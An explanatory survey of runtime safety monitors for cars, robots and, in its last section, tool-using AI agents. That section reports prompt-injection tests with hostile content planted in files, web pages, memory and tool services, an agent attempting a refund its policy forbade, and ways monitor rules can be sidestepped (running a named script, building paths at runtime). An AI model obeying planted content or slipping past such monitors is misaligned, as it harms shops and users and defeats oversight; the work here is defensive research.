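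In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used STPA to build working monitors for a simulated emergency-braking system. A braking controller brakes in three stages as a collision gets closer, and a separate speed controller operates the throttle. The speed controller releases the throttle in response to a status signal from the braking controller.

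The losses included injury in a collision, and one of the hazards was too short a distance to the object ahead. The unsafe actions included braking too late, braking too briefly and applying the throttle during emergency braking. Gautham and colleagues then looked for possible causes of this last action and wrote a rule to detect each one:

- The speed controller may ignore the status signal. If the status shows braking, the throttle must be released.
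- The car's internal network may deliver the status late. The time between successive messages must stay below a limit.
- The braking controller may fail to update the status. If the car is decelerating harder than a set value, the status must show braking.

The researchers tested the monitors by injecting faults, first corrupting the status signal so that the car braked and accelerated at the same time. After four seconds, the distance to the object ahead had fallen to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The rule that compares deceleration with status had detected the fault well before that. The other two monitors detected nothing, because the speed controller was responding correctly to the false status and the messages were arriving on time.

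In the second test, a simulated attacker sent extra messages over the network, which delayed the distance and speed readings sent to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the delay. A monitor on the braking controller also detected the problem, but much later, using a rule that the car must be slowing down whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time needed to stop.

The tests are a good reason to check several places in a system, since a fault may be visible early in only one of them. They can't show how many hazards STPA misses, because the researchers injected only faults their analysis had already found. They also don't show whether an intervention would have prevented the collision, because the monitors only detected the faults.

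### Where hazards drop out

Hazard analysis misses some hazards. HAZOP varies the elements of a diagram, so analysts may overlook anything the diagram omits, such as a stray animal on the runway. They also judge which deviations are meaningful. For the airport robot, they set aside 1,397 of the 1,623 deviations, probably with good reason in nearly every case, but no calculation can confirm that. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) says the method's main limit is that this stage requires considerable expertise.

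Other hazards are on the list, but the monitor has no signal or intervention to deal with them. The monitor could address only four of the airport robot's ten hazards. Operating procedures had to address five, including the danger of working on a runway open to planes, and the robot's mechanical design had to address one. For the Kuka robot, the monitor could handle seven of 13 safety conditions. These fractions don't measure rule coverage, because some hazards occur far more often than others.

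Sometimes the designer can replace an objective with one the monitor can check. The airport robot has to be off the runway if a plane makes an emergency landing. To drive itself off, it would need its navigation, motors and battery to work, and it couldn't measure its battery charge precisely. Masson proposed that the operator fetch it instead. The operator would need to know where it was, so the rule became that the robot must not move while its communication link is down. The monitor can check this from the robot's speed and the time since the last contact. But the new rule protects the aircraft only if the operator can reach the robot in time.

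An extra sensor can also make it possible to check an objective. The airport robot has to pass its arm over the lights but keep away from people, and its two laser scanners near the ground couldn't tell lights from people. If the robot had stopped for every obstacle, it couldn't have measured the lights. A third scanner on the arm solved this by detecting only taller objects.

This is harder on a public road. Ferreira and colleagues consider a car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can't distinguish the two, and a simple rule can't be applied directly to raw camera pixels, so the rule has to use the output of a neural network.

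A rule can also miss a hazard when its assumptions no longer hold. The airport robot's collision rule assumes that low obstacles don't move. Its stopping threshold assumes that nothing on the runway moves faster than a pedestrian at 5 km/h, because an operating procedure keeps vehicles away. If someone ignores the procedure and drives a van towards the robot at 30 km/h, the van covers six times the distance the threshold allows for.

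In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) look for such assumptions in the *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. For each claim, engineers ask what could make it false in service, what evidence would reveal this, and how much of that evidence should trigger a response. If the claim is that a car's object detector meets its safety requirement, the evidence against it could be the number of objects missed across the fleet. If the claim is that the test vehicle was representative, the evidence could be a report that someone has since modified the cars.

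For the airport robot, the same method would mean recording any obstacle that moves faster than 5 km/h. Many of these checks are office procedures that can't stop a vehicle, but they can show engineers, before anyone gets hurt, that a rule needs rewriting.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a car industry standard for hazards that arise even though no component is broken. Their causes include a specification that leaves out a situation or a sensor with too short a range. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples.

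| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An ordinary stop at a junction | Following a car on ice with a rule set for dry roads |
| Unknown | A strange vehicle that nobody considered but the car handles well | A situation that nobody considered and the car handles badly |

Engineers try to reduce the number of both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. Analysis and testing uncover unknown scenarios. A new rule, a better design or a narrower operating domain can then make a known unsafe scenario safe.

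A rule can cover a scenario that nobody foresaw. A rule against hitting anything solid covers a sofa on the motorway, even if nobody thought of sofas. A known hazard, such as the airport robot's uncertain battery charge, can still lack a rule. Designers can also add protections that don't need a rule for the particular hazard.

Unknown scenarios can consist entirely of familiar things. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A pedestrian stands at a junction with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. But if the person is a road worker and the pole is not fixed in the ground, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to show "slow".

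The junction and the roadworks both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, and any reasonable set of training images includes all three. The rule "stop at the sign, then go when the way is clear" is correct at the junction, but a car that obeyed it at the roadworks could meet oncoming traffic in a single open lane.

To separate the two cases, the monitor needs a signal for whether the pole is fixed. Koopman suggests several clues, including bright work clothing, visible roadworks, the position of the pole and a detailed map. None is fully reliable, since the roadworks may be around a corner and the map may be wrong. Koopman's team also once found that a perception system had difficulty detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

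Analysts have to find the few hazardous combinations of objects, but there are too many combinations to examine them all. With 100 kinds of object, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even ignoring where the objects are and what they are doing.

### Why more driving may not complete the list

If analysis can't find every hazard, driving might reveal the rest. Whether this works depends on how many different hazards remain. Suppose that the hazards missing from the list together cause one dangerous event per million miles. There are *N* types, all equally frequent, and engineers permanently fix each type the first time it occurs. After *m* million miles, the chance that a given type has not yet occurred is about e^(−*m*/*N*). The fixes therefore remove, on average, a share of the risk equal to

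1 − e^(−*m*/*N*).

The table gives the results after 100 million miles.

| | 10 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events expected without fixes | 100 | 100 |
| Expected events per type | 10 | 0.001 |
| Types that occur at least once | Practically all | About 100 |
| Share of the risk that fixes remove | More than 99.99 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

If there are 100,000 types of dangerous event, the engineers have fixed about 100 separate problems, and the car now has a dangerous event every 1.001 million miles instead of every million. They would need about 69 billion miles of driving to halve the risk.

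In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) made this argument using a billion miles of testing, about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100,000 types of event, testing over that distance reveals only 1 per cent of them and lengthens the interval between events to 1.01 million miles. Such a distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very rare types together account for much of the total.

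Real hazards vary in frequency, which can make early progress a more misleading guide to later progress than if all hazards were equally frequent. Suppose ten common types cause half of the events and 100,000 rare types cause the other half. All ten common types will probably appear in the first 100 million miles, and fixing them nearly halves the risk. About 50 more events occur in the next 100 million miles, almost all of new types, but fixing these removes only about 0.05 per cent of the remaining risk.

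Nobody has shown that road hazards follow exactly this pattern, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides. Engineers can get some idea from their own incident records. If most incidents are still the first of their kind, much of the remaining risk probably comes from types that haven't occurred yet.

The calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one type. One broad rule might cover thousands of types, which would make progress much faster, but a fix may also not work at all. Koopman suspects this is especially likely when one neural network does most of the driving, because engineers may not know which training data would correct a bad behavior. He concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that vehicles also need a way to detect surprising situations.

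### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Five recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, are examples of learning from problems found in service. They concern Waymo's whole driving system and do not show how an independent monitor performed.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers the school-bus recall of 10 December 2025, Waymo's cars could stop for a school bus and then drive off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had responded to the bus, so the error was in deciding when it was safe to leave. All the affected cars had new software by the time of the filing. Koopman nevertheless uses school buses as an example of how hard retraining can be, citing a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars.

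On 6 May 2026, Waymo filed a recall over flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping. The signal was available, but the response was too weak. NHTSA (2026) stated in its letter about the recall that Waymo was still developing the final remedy. As a temporary measure, the company had updated its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April.

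Closed freeway lanes led to two recalls. The first, which Waymo reported on 12 June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's letter (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that robotaxis around Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure.

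The 2 July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possible cause resembles the conflicts between rules that Machin and colleagues' method checks for. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June so that the cars detect construction zones and avoid entering them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the regulator's data.

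The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. In another case, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

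On 20 November, Waymo announced a second recall over closed lanes. According to Rivers, it covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet. At the end of November, the company still had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways.

Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day, again of 4,488 vehicles, because the cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. It had corrected this with a software update before filing the recall. The situation is similar to Koopman's example of the road worker, because a person in the road changes what an ordinary traffic signal means.

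The two closed-lane recalls show how hard it is to tell whether engineers have fixed a type of hazard. There were 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but without the freeway mileage for each period, we can't tell whether the June update reduced the rate. The update may have helped with some closures and failed on others, because a line of cones, a closed ramp and a row of police cars all mean that a lane is closed but look different to a perception system.

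### Turning an incident into a rule

After an incident, the engineer has to decide how broad the new rule should be. For the spring incidents, a narrow rule could have forbidden a car to pass a ramp-closure sign. That rule would have interrupted few journeys, but it wouldn't have applied to cones in the middle of a freeway. Even a broader rule against crossing any line of cones wouldn't have covered the rolling roadblock.

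The broadest rule is to stay off freeways. It covers every kind of freeway closure, and the monitor needs only the car's position and a map to enforce it. Waymo in effect chose this rule when it withdrew from freeways, giving up every freeway journey. Its tighter weather limits after the flooding problem follow the same logic. When a car can't reliably recognise a hazard, the company can keep it away from places and conditions where the hazard is likely.

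Before using a new rule, engineers can run it on recordings of earlier journeys to see how often it would have intervened when nothing was wrong. They must also check it against the existing rules, because a rule to stop at cones, for example, may conflict with one to keep clear of fast traffic behind. Recordings are less useful for testing the fallback, because they contain only what happened without it. Engineers need a simulator or a test track for that.

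Companies that waited for injuries would ignore most of the evidence. Koopman argues that an event that could have been severe is a safety problem even if nobody was hurt, and that companies should fix it the first time they see it. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn fit this description.

Software can also generate candidate rules by finding conditions that always held in records of normal operation. Masson describes a study in which such a program produced the sensible rule that a drone may land only on a level platform. The method needs extensive test data, and it can't separate safety requirements from coincidences. If the drone had flown only on calm days, the program might also produce a rule against landing in wind. Someone who understands drones still has to decide which of the two rules belongs in the monitor.

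## Protecting against hazards that no rule names

Hazard analysis and incident reports always leave some hazards without a rule. Designers can still reduce the danger from these unidentified hazards by restricting the system to conditions where they have shown it to be safe, adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs, or letting the system call a person for help.

### Permit-only rules

Most of the rules described so far forbid something, such as driving too close to the car ahead, and allow everything else. A *permit-only* rule allows only what is on a list. Suppose workers dig a trench in the grass beside a runway, and nobody marks it on the map that Masson's airport robot uses. A rule that permits only the strip someone inspected that evening will keep the robot out of the trench, even if nobody thought of trenches, whereas a rule against entering prohibited zones won't. The drawback is that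 the robot can't use the rest of the grass, nearly all of which is harmless. The rule also fails if the workers dig through the strip after the inspection.

Certified control applies the same principle to single actions. Its monitor blocks any action that arrives without good evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, applies the principle to whole tasks and calls this *runtime admission*. Before a robot starts a task, an admission check compares its software, tools, health and surroundings with those for which engineers have evidence. The check then allows, restricts or refuses the task, or refers it to a person. For example, a robot that engineers tested in an empty workspace might have to slow down near people. The check has to continue during the task, because any of these conditions can change.

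The list of permitted conditions must be specific. A label such as "indoor operation" leaves out the load, the tool and how close people come to the robot, and tests with one gripper don't show that the robot is safe with another. A system that permits only the listed conditions therefore blocks many tasks that would have gone well, and engineers need new evidence for each task they want to add.

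A vehicle's operating domain is its list of permitted conditions. Hogan reported for the car site InsideEVs that Waymo's withdrawal from freeways left its robotaxis mainly on local roads and minor state highways. The withdrawal doesn't help with hazards that also occur on local roads, such as misreading a police officer's hand signals. A company can also narrow its domain in one way while widening it in another. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities by August, and the cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.

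### Small operating regions

Koopman and colleagues suggest using small regions, each with its own proven limits, instead of one fixed following distance. In their example, two cars travel at 25 m/s and the one behind takes half a second to respond. Each region covers a range of braking ability for each car, and its limit is the following distance needed for the worst combination within those ranges. The distances run from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent braking behind one with poor braking, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface. Without the regions, the rear car would always have to leave 727 metres.

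Engineers can reproduce each region's worst case on a test track. They can define narrow regions for common conditions, such as 54 to 56 mph on a dry, fairly flat divided highway, because short following distances are most useful there. One broad, cautious region can cover icy hills. If events force the car out of every normal region, it enters a *defensive region*, where it usually stops.

Software moves the car between regions as its estimate of the conditions changes. The estimate can be based on general expectations as well as measurements. A child often runs after a ball that rolls into the street, so the software can move the car into a region with a very low speed limit even if it has detected only the ball. On a bridge in near-freezing weather, it can move the car into a region that allows for ice, even if no sensor has detected any.

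The proof for one region does not protect a car that is actually in another. Suppose the software selects the region where the car can brake at 0.6 *g* or more and the lead car can brake at no more than 1 *g*. The limit for that region is 40.5 metres. But the car is on a slippery patch and can brake at only 0.3 *g*, so it needs 100.1 metres. If the lead car brakes at 1 *g*, the car behind hits it at about 67 km/h, even though every calculation for the selected region was correct. The opposite mistake makes the car less useful, because it leaves 100 metres where 40 would do and other drivers keep pulling into the gap.

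Koopman and colleagues accept this weakness. They aim to separate what engineers can prove (the limit within each region) from what stays uncertain (the choice of region). The overall safety claim is only as strong as that choice. If the car selects the wrong region for one hour in 10,000, the proofs don't apply during that hour. The researchers recommend using separate regions only where the car can tell them apart, and suggest that the car might occasionally try its brakes to check which region it is in.

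Some changes happen too quickly for the software to respond. For example, a spilled cargo of slime eels can make a dry road slippery without warning. The regions also distinguish only the conditions that engineers chose to measure. If the regions depend on grip, slope and traffic, a junction where a road worker is holding a stop sign is in the same region as one with a permanent sign.

### How a novelty detector scores an input

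A novelty detector learns what ordinary inputs look like and scores each new input by how much it differs from them. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues describe one method that uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. Engineers train it on ordinary images, and the score is the error in the rebuilt image. But Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AD4AD* that autoencoders sometimes rebuild strange objects well too, so those objects get low scores.

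Other detectors compare *features*, which are numbers that a trained network calculates from the image. If a feature has mean *m* and standard deviation *s* in the training data, a new value *x* gets the score

|*x* − *m*| / *s*.

The *Mahalanobis distance* extends this to many features and accounts for correlations between them. Another method stores the features of ordinary images and scores a new image by the distance from its features to the nearest stored ones.

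These two methods can disagree. Koopman describes a system whose training data include dry roads and wet roads but no damp ones. Suppose a feature measures wetness, with values from 0 to 2 for the dry images and from 8 to 10 for an equal number of wet images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 4. The formula gives a damp road with a value of 5 a score of zero, the most ordinary score possible, although no training image resembles it. The other method can detect the difference because the nearest stored image is 3 units away. Both methods give a flooded road with a value of 21 a high score.

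An alarm doesn't identify the object, and running the same network again may not help. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs. They advise designers to choose a response that doesn't depend on getting a better classification, which for a car could mean slowing down or stopping.

### From unusual pictures to wrong actions

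Genilotti and colleagues tested eight detectors on simulated road scenes after training them only on normal images. The best reached an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are true. The score is somewhat inflated because the researchers set each threshold to the value that worked best on the test images. The detectors were much worse at locating the strange object than at noticing that an image contained one, so a car can use the alarm to slow down but not to steer around the object.

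An unusual object may be harmless. According to *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), two older detectors flagged tree trunks in forests as unknown objects. The paper's method avoided these false alarms while still finding armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats. A situation can also be dangerous when every object in it is familiar, as when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars.

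Whether an alarm is useful depends on how the car responds to the scene. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A stop sign printed on a billboard is unusual, but the car should drive on, and braking hard could cause a crash. A fire hose across the road can look like flat debris, but the car must stop.

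Their monitor is meant to judge this using a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and produces text. This is a kind of *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The model receives a 2.5-second video clip that ends before the car's decisive action, and predicts whether a good driver would continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did.

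On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 85 of 110 wrong actions and raised 15 false alarms on the 125 correct ones. In a variant of the test with hand-picked decision times, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to respond to a real hazard, the errors for which a last safeguard matters most. It took a median of 47 seconds per clip, far too slow for driving.

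Smaller models are faster. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) used one to check driving video in about half a second. It caught 51 of 66 hazards but raised 84 false alarms in 180 normal cases. They aimed to catch at least 90 per cent of hazards and to have at least 80 per cent of alarms be true. They consider the second goal met because 82.8 per cent of alarms were true in a test on still images of roads. However, 79 per cent of those images showed road damage, so flagging images at random would have done almost as well on this measure.

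Runwal and colleagues also found that a compression method that worked well on still images cut the share of hazards the model caught on video from 77 per cent to 11 per cent. They conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer until it catches more hazards.

The best result on real road images comes from Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*. They used a large model to label thousands of images, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a small model on the labelled images. On a balanced test set of 1,020 images, the small model caught 90.8 per cent of the anomalies and classified 93.8 per cent of all the images correctly.

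*RC-NF* (2026) describes a detector for robots that estimates how probable the robot's state and the movements of nearby objects are during normal work. It detected anomalies on a real robot within 100 milliseconds, whereas monitors that use a vision-language model to reason in several steps take seconds. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) combines a fast detector with a slower language model. The detector compares each observation with the robot's past experience, and the language model runs only if something looks new, to assess whether it matters for safety and choose a response.

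### Why most alarms can be false

In the test by Adejumo and colleagues, 85 of the 100 alarms were true. But nearly half of the clips showed a wrong action, and a car that acted wrongly that often would not be on the road. The table shows what the same monitor would do with 100,000 clips if one in 1,000 showed a wrong action.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | 77 | 23 | 100 |
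| Correct action | 11,988 | 87,912 | 99,900 |

Only one alarm in 157 is now true, although the monitor is exactly as good as before. In general, if a share *p* of cases is anomalous, and the monitor catches a share *r* of these and raises false alarms on a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are true is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The next table applies this to all three monitors. The false-alarm rate for Brusnicki and colleagues assumes that exactly half of their test images were anomalous.

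| Monitor | Anomalies in the test | Caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms if one case in 1,000 is anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues | About 50% | 91% | About 3% | 2.8% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 47% | 77% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Runwal and colleagues | 27% | 77% | 47% | 0.2% |

For half of its alarms to be true at this rate, Adejumo and colleagues' monitor could raise only about one false alarm for every 1,300 correct actions. It now raises about one for every eight. A mild response, such as easing off the accelerator, might be acceptable even if most alarms are false, but an emergency stop would not be.

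Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alarms in a row. If a monitor with the figures in the first table required three in a row, and its errors were independent, about one alarm in five would be true, but it would catch only 46 per cent of the anomalies. Errors on successive views of the same scene are unlikely to be independent. A mural that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a moment later, so waiting would remove fewer false alarms than calculated here.

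### Dietterich's argument against a guarantee

Better detectors will improve these figures, but Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, argues that none can come with a guarantee. A detector scores features, so if an unknown danger has the same features as something familiar, both get the same score and no formula or threshold can tell them apart. A guarantee would therefore need features that separate every unknown thing from every known one. Nobody can prove that a set of features does this, because the proof would have to cover things nobody has encountered.

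If the features record only which objects are present, the scene of the road worker with the stop sign has the same features as an ordinary junction with a pedestrian, a pole and a sign.

Useful features leave out irrelevant details, and nobody knows in advance which details are irrelevant to an unforeseen hazard. If the detector kept every detail, two scenes would hardly ever have the same features, but every new image would also differ from every stored one, and the detector would still have to work out which differences matter.

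*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that networks trained to estimate the probability of an image can rate anomalous images as very likely, because some of them track patterns among pixels instead of meaning. In tests on a robotic crane, *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) reports that a small language model had difficulty producing distinct features from raw joint measurements. The researchers therefore translated speeds into five phrases, from "very slow" to "very fast". The phrases add meaning, but the detector can no longer distinguish between speeds in the same category.

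Dietterich argues that no guarantee can cover everything unknown, but he still regards foundation models for images as a practical way forward because they capture so much of the known variation in the world. He adds that prediction has the same difficulty as perception. A car may recognise someone on a new kind of personal vehicle but have no basis for predicting how that person will move. Engineers can prove safety under stated assumptions, and Dietterich suggests measuring progress by how far they can reduce those assumptions.

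### Calling a person

People can often make sense of a scene that is new to them. Robotaxi companies therefore employ remote assistants, whom a vehicle can contact when its software is unsure. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not viable for general use without them. For this to be safe, he writes, four things have to go right:

1. The vehicle asks for help when it needs it.
2. The assistant understands the scene.
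3. The assistant has the time and the controls to resolve the problem.
4. The assistant makes the right decision.

Getting a system to ask a person for help at the right moment is technically hard, because machine-learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A car that misreads a scene with high confidence won't request help. Designers can lower the level of uncertainty that triggers a request, but most of the extra requests will be unnecessary, for the same reason that most novelty alarms are false.

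Once the call arrives, a live camera view may not show what matters. Koopman's examples include whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit, whether something is under the tyres, and whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant may need to watch a recording of what led up to the call. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover also include the hazard, the available actions and the time remaining. Both sides must know who is in control, or each may wait for the other to act.

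All this could take tens of seconds, by Koopman's estimate. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple scenarios. A car at 20 m/s covers 400 metres in that time. The paper also cites a study in which operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. An assistant who understands the problem may still be unable to solve it, for instance if company policy forbids moving the car remotely.

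Finally, the assistant can be wrong. If the software can't tell whether a traffic light is red and the assistant wrongly says it is green, the car can't catch the error before it drives into the junction.

A chain of four steps is less likely to succeed than any one of them. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds 81 per cent of the time.

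Koopman also warns that many vehicles may need help at once, for example in a power outage. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 25 assistants, each car calls once every two hours, and each call takes two minutes. On a normal day, about 17 assistants are busy at any moment. If traffic lights fail across the city and 300 cars call together, the assistants need 24 minutes to answer them all. The company can hire more people, who will have little to do on most days, or let cars block junctions while they wait for help.

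### Combining the remedies

The remedies work best in sequence. Limits on the operating domain keep speeds low enough for the system to respond, a novelty detector triggers a cautious action, and that action gives a person time to take over. Christensen and colleagues built most of this sequence for a small vessel. After an alert, a vision-language model receives a camera image with up to 15 short paths drawn on the water and selects either one of them or the option to stay in place. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

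On 40 harbour scenes, most human raters found the best model's chosen action acceptable in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent for always staying put and 50 per cent for always taking the path furthest to starboard. With so few scenes, the size of the model's advantage is uncertain. The model took about 16 seconds to choose. The models tested mostly recognised fires but often missed the small flag that warns of divers in the water, or mistook a distant person overboard for a buoy. These were 2025 models, and newer ones might well do better. In five runs on the real vessel, the sequence from alert to human control worked, but the researchers raised each alert by hand, so the runs didn't test whether the system would have detected the hazard itself.

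The remedies can all fail in the same way, by not detecting the hazard. At the junction with the road worker, measurements of grip and traffic place the car in an ordinary operating region. The novelty detector finds three familiar objects, and the software's confidence is high, so it doesn't call an assistant. If all three checks rely on the same cameras and network, this is a common-cause failure.

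Koopman and colleagues suggest using reports from other vehicles and roadside equipment to choose the operating region, even if the reports are not fully reliable. A report of roadworks could put the car into a more cautious region before it reaches the worker. A false report would only slow the car down, as long as the car never treats the absence of a report as evidence that the road is clear.

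The remedies also all need a safe state in which the system can wait, because without one, neither an alarm nor a call for help will prevent the harm. A car on a quiet street can usually stop until help arrives, but a robot that is balancing or supporting a person can't simply stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends choosing the safe state for each task, such as putting down a load or retreating slowly.

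Unlike most safeguards, low speed reduces harm even when neither people nor software recognise the hazard. A car at 20 km/h has less than a sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a company could start by limiting its cars to under 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then allow higher speeds region by region as engineers validate each one. Passengers would have slow journeys at first, and the cars would have to stay off fast roads.

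## Monitoring AI agents that act through software tools

An AI agent that handles refunds for a shop is controlled by a large language model, a network trained to produce text. It acts by calling *tools*, which are ordinary programs such as a database search or a payment function, so the agent has no speed to limit and no sensors that fog can obscure. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, a surrounding program runs the tool, and the result returns to the model as text. A monitor in the surrounding program can stop any call before it takes effect.

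In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe an agent program built so that the model only proposes actions and the host application authorises them. They acknowledge that this gives no formal safety guarantee. The host will still authorise a harmful call if its information is wrong or if no rule covers the harm.

### What the monitor reads instead of sensors

The monitor's signals are now records instead of measurements. The table lists them for an agent that is about to refund an order.

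| Signal | In the refund example | Where it comes from | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and arguments | The refund tool, an order number and a payment method | The model | The model picks the wrong tool or invents a number |
| Tool description | "Refunds a delivered order" | The tool's developer | The description is out of date or deliberately misleading |
| Returned data | Order details from an earlier call | The tool, often with text from outsiders | A customer's note contains false statements or hidden instructions |
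| Session history | All calls and replies so far | The program that runs the agent | The log is accurate, but the replies in it are false |
| Database state | The payment method on the order | The shop's own systems | The record is old, or the agent has changed it |

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of language model and agent software on 328 cases, each with harmful content planted in one of six places: the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on "skill", the agent's stored memory, or a tool service whose description and replies the attacker controlled. Outsiders can reach several of these places. In 4,461 of the 6,560 runs (68 per cent), the agent did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe. They designed the cases to provoke harm and added no defences, so this figure does not show how often agents act unsafely in ordinary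 work.

In 97 per cent of the unsafe runs, the agent also delivered the work the user had asked for, so someone who checked only the finished document would have missed the harm. Zhou and colleagues found it by examining files, state changes and receipts from the services the agent had contacted. A monitor needs the same kind of evidence.

### A refund rule, part by part

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing agent rules. Each rule has a *trigger*, the event that makes the monitor evaluate it, usually a call to a particular tool. The *check* is a list of yes-or-no conditions, and the rule fires only if all of them are true. When the rule fires, the *enforcement* can stop the agent, ask the user to approve the action, run a fixed action, or make the model reconsider.

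A widely used set of customer-service tests, τ-bench, has a policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card that the customer already has. In AgentSpec's form, the rule could look like this, where an exclamation mark means "not":

```
rule @check_refund
trigger refund_order
check
  !is_original_payment_method
  !is_customers_own_gift_card
enforce stop
end
```

Each part relies on different signals:

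| Part | Signals it relies on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The tool name in the model's call | Another tool, such as one that issues store credit, also pays out money |
| First condition | Order number and payment method from the call; original method from the database | The order belongs to someone else |
| Second condition | Payment method from the call; the customer's gift cards from the database | The monitor has the wrong customer |
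| Enforcement | The monitor's position between the model and the tool | The agent can reach the payment system by another route |

Asking the user to approve an action is a poor way to enforce a policy that the user wants to break. In one τ-bench test, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund through PayPal and threatens to complain. The customer would approve the refund, so the approval request has to go to an employee. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted this refund even though its instructions contained the policy against it. With their monitor, Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

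Agent-C's version of the rule mixes strong and weak signals. It checks for the original payment method by comparing the argument with the order record, but its gift-card condition only tests whether the argument contains the text "gift_card". Unless the refund tool makes its own check, that condition would accept another customer's card.

### Calls that do not show their effect

A rule against deleting files is harder to write, because agents often delete files by running code. The rule then triggers on a call to the Python interpreter and checks the program's text for destructive commands such as "rm". If the agent runs an existing script called "cleanup.py", the call contains only the script's name. A program can also build a file path while it runs, so the path never appears in the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data move through the program would make their checks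 more accurate.

Researchers tested rules that check a program's text on 25 kinds of risky code, with 30 instructions for each. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Most of the unflagged programs lacked the flaw that the instruction had asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them (17 per cent) harmless. Rules that check only a program's text can therefore miss risky code and flag harmless code.

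The monitor can do better by examining the machine as well as the call. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a checker for typed commands that finds the installed program, confirms that the command is well formed, and checks that the installed version accepts each option. It sometimes rejects a valid command, but the agent can recover from that, whereas a command that does the wrong thing without an error message may be impossible to undo.

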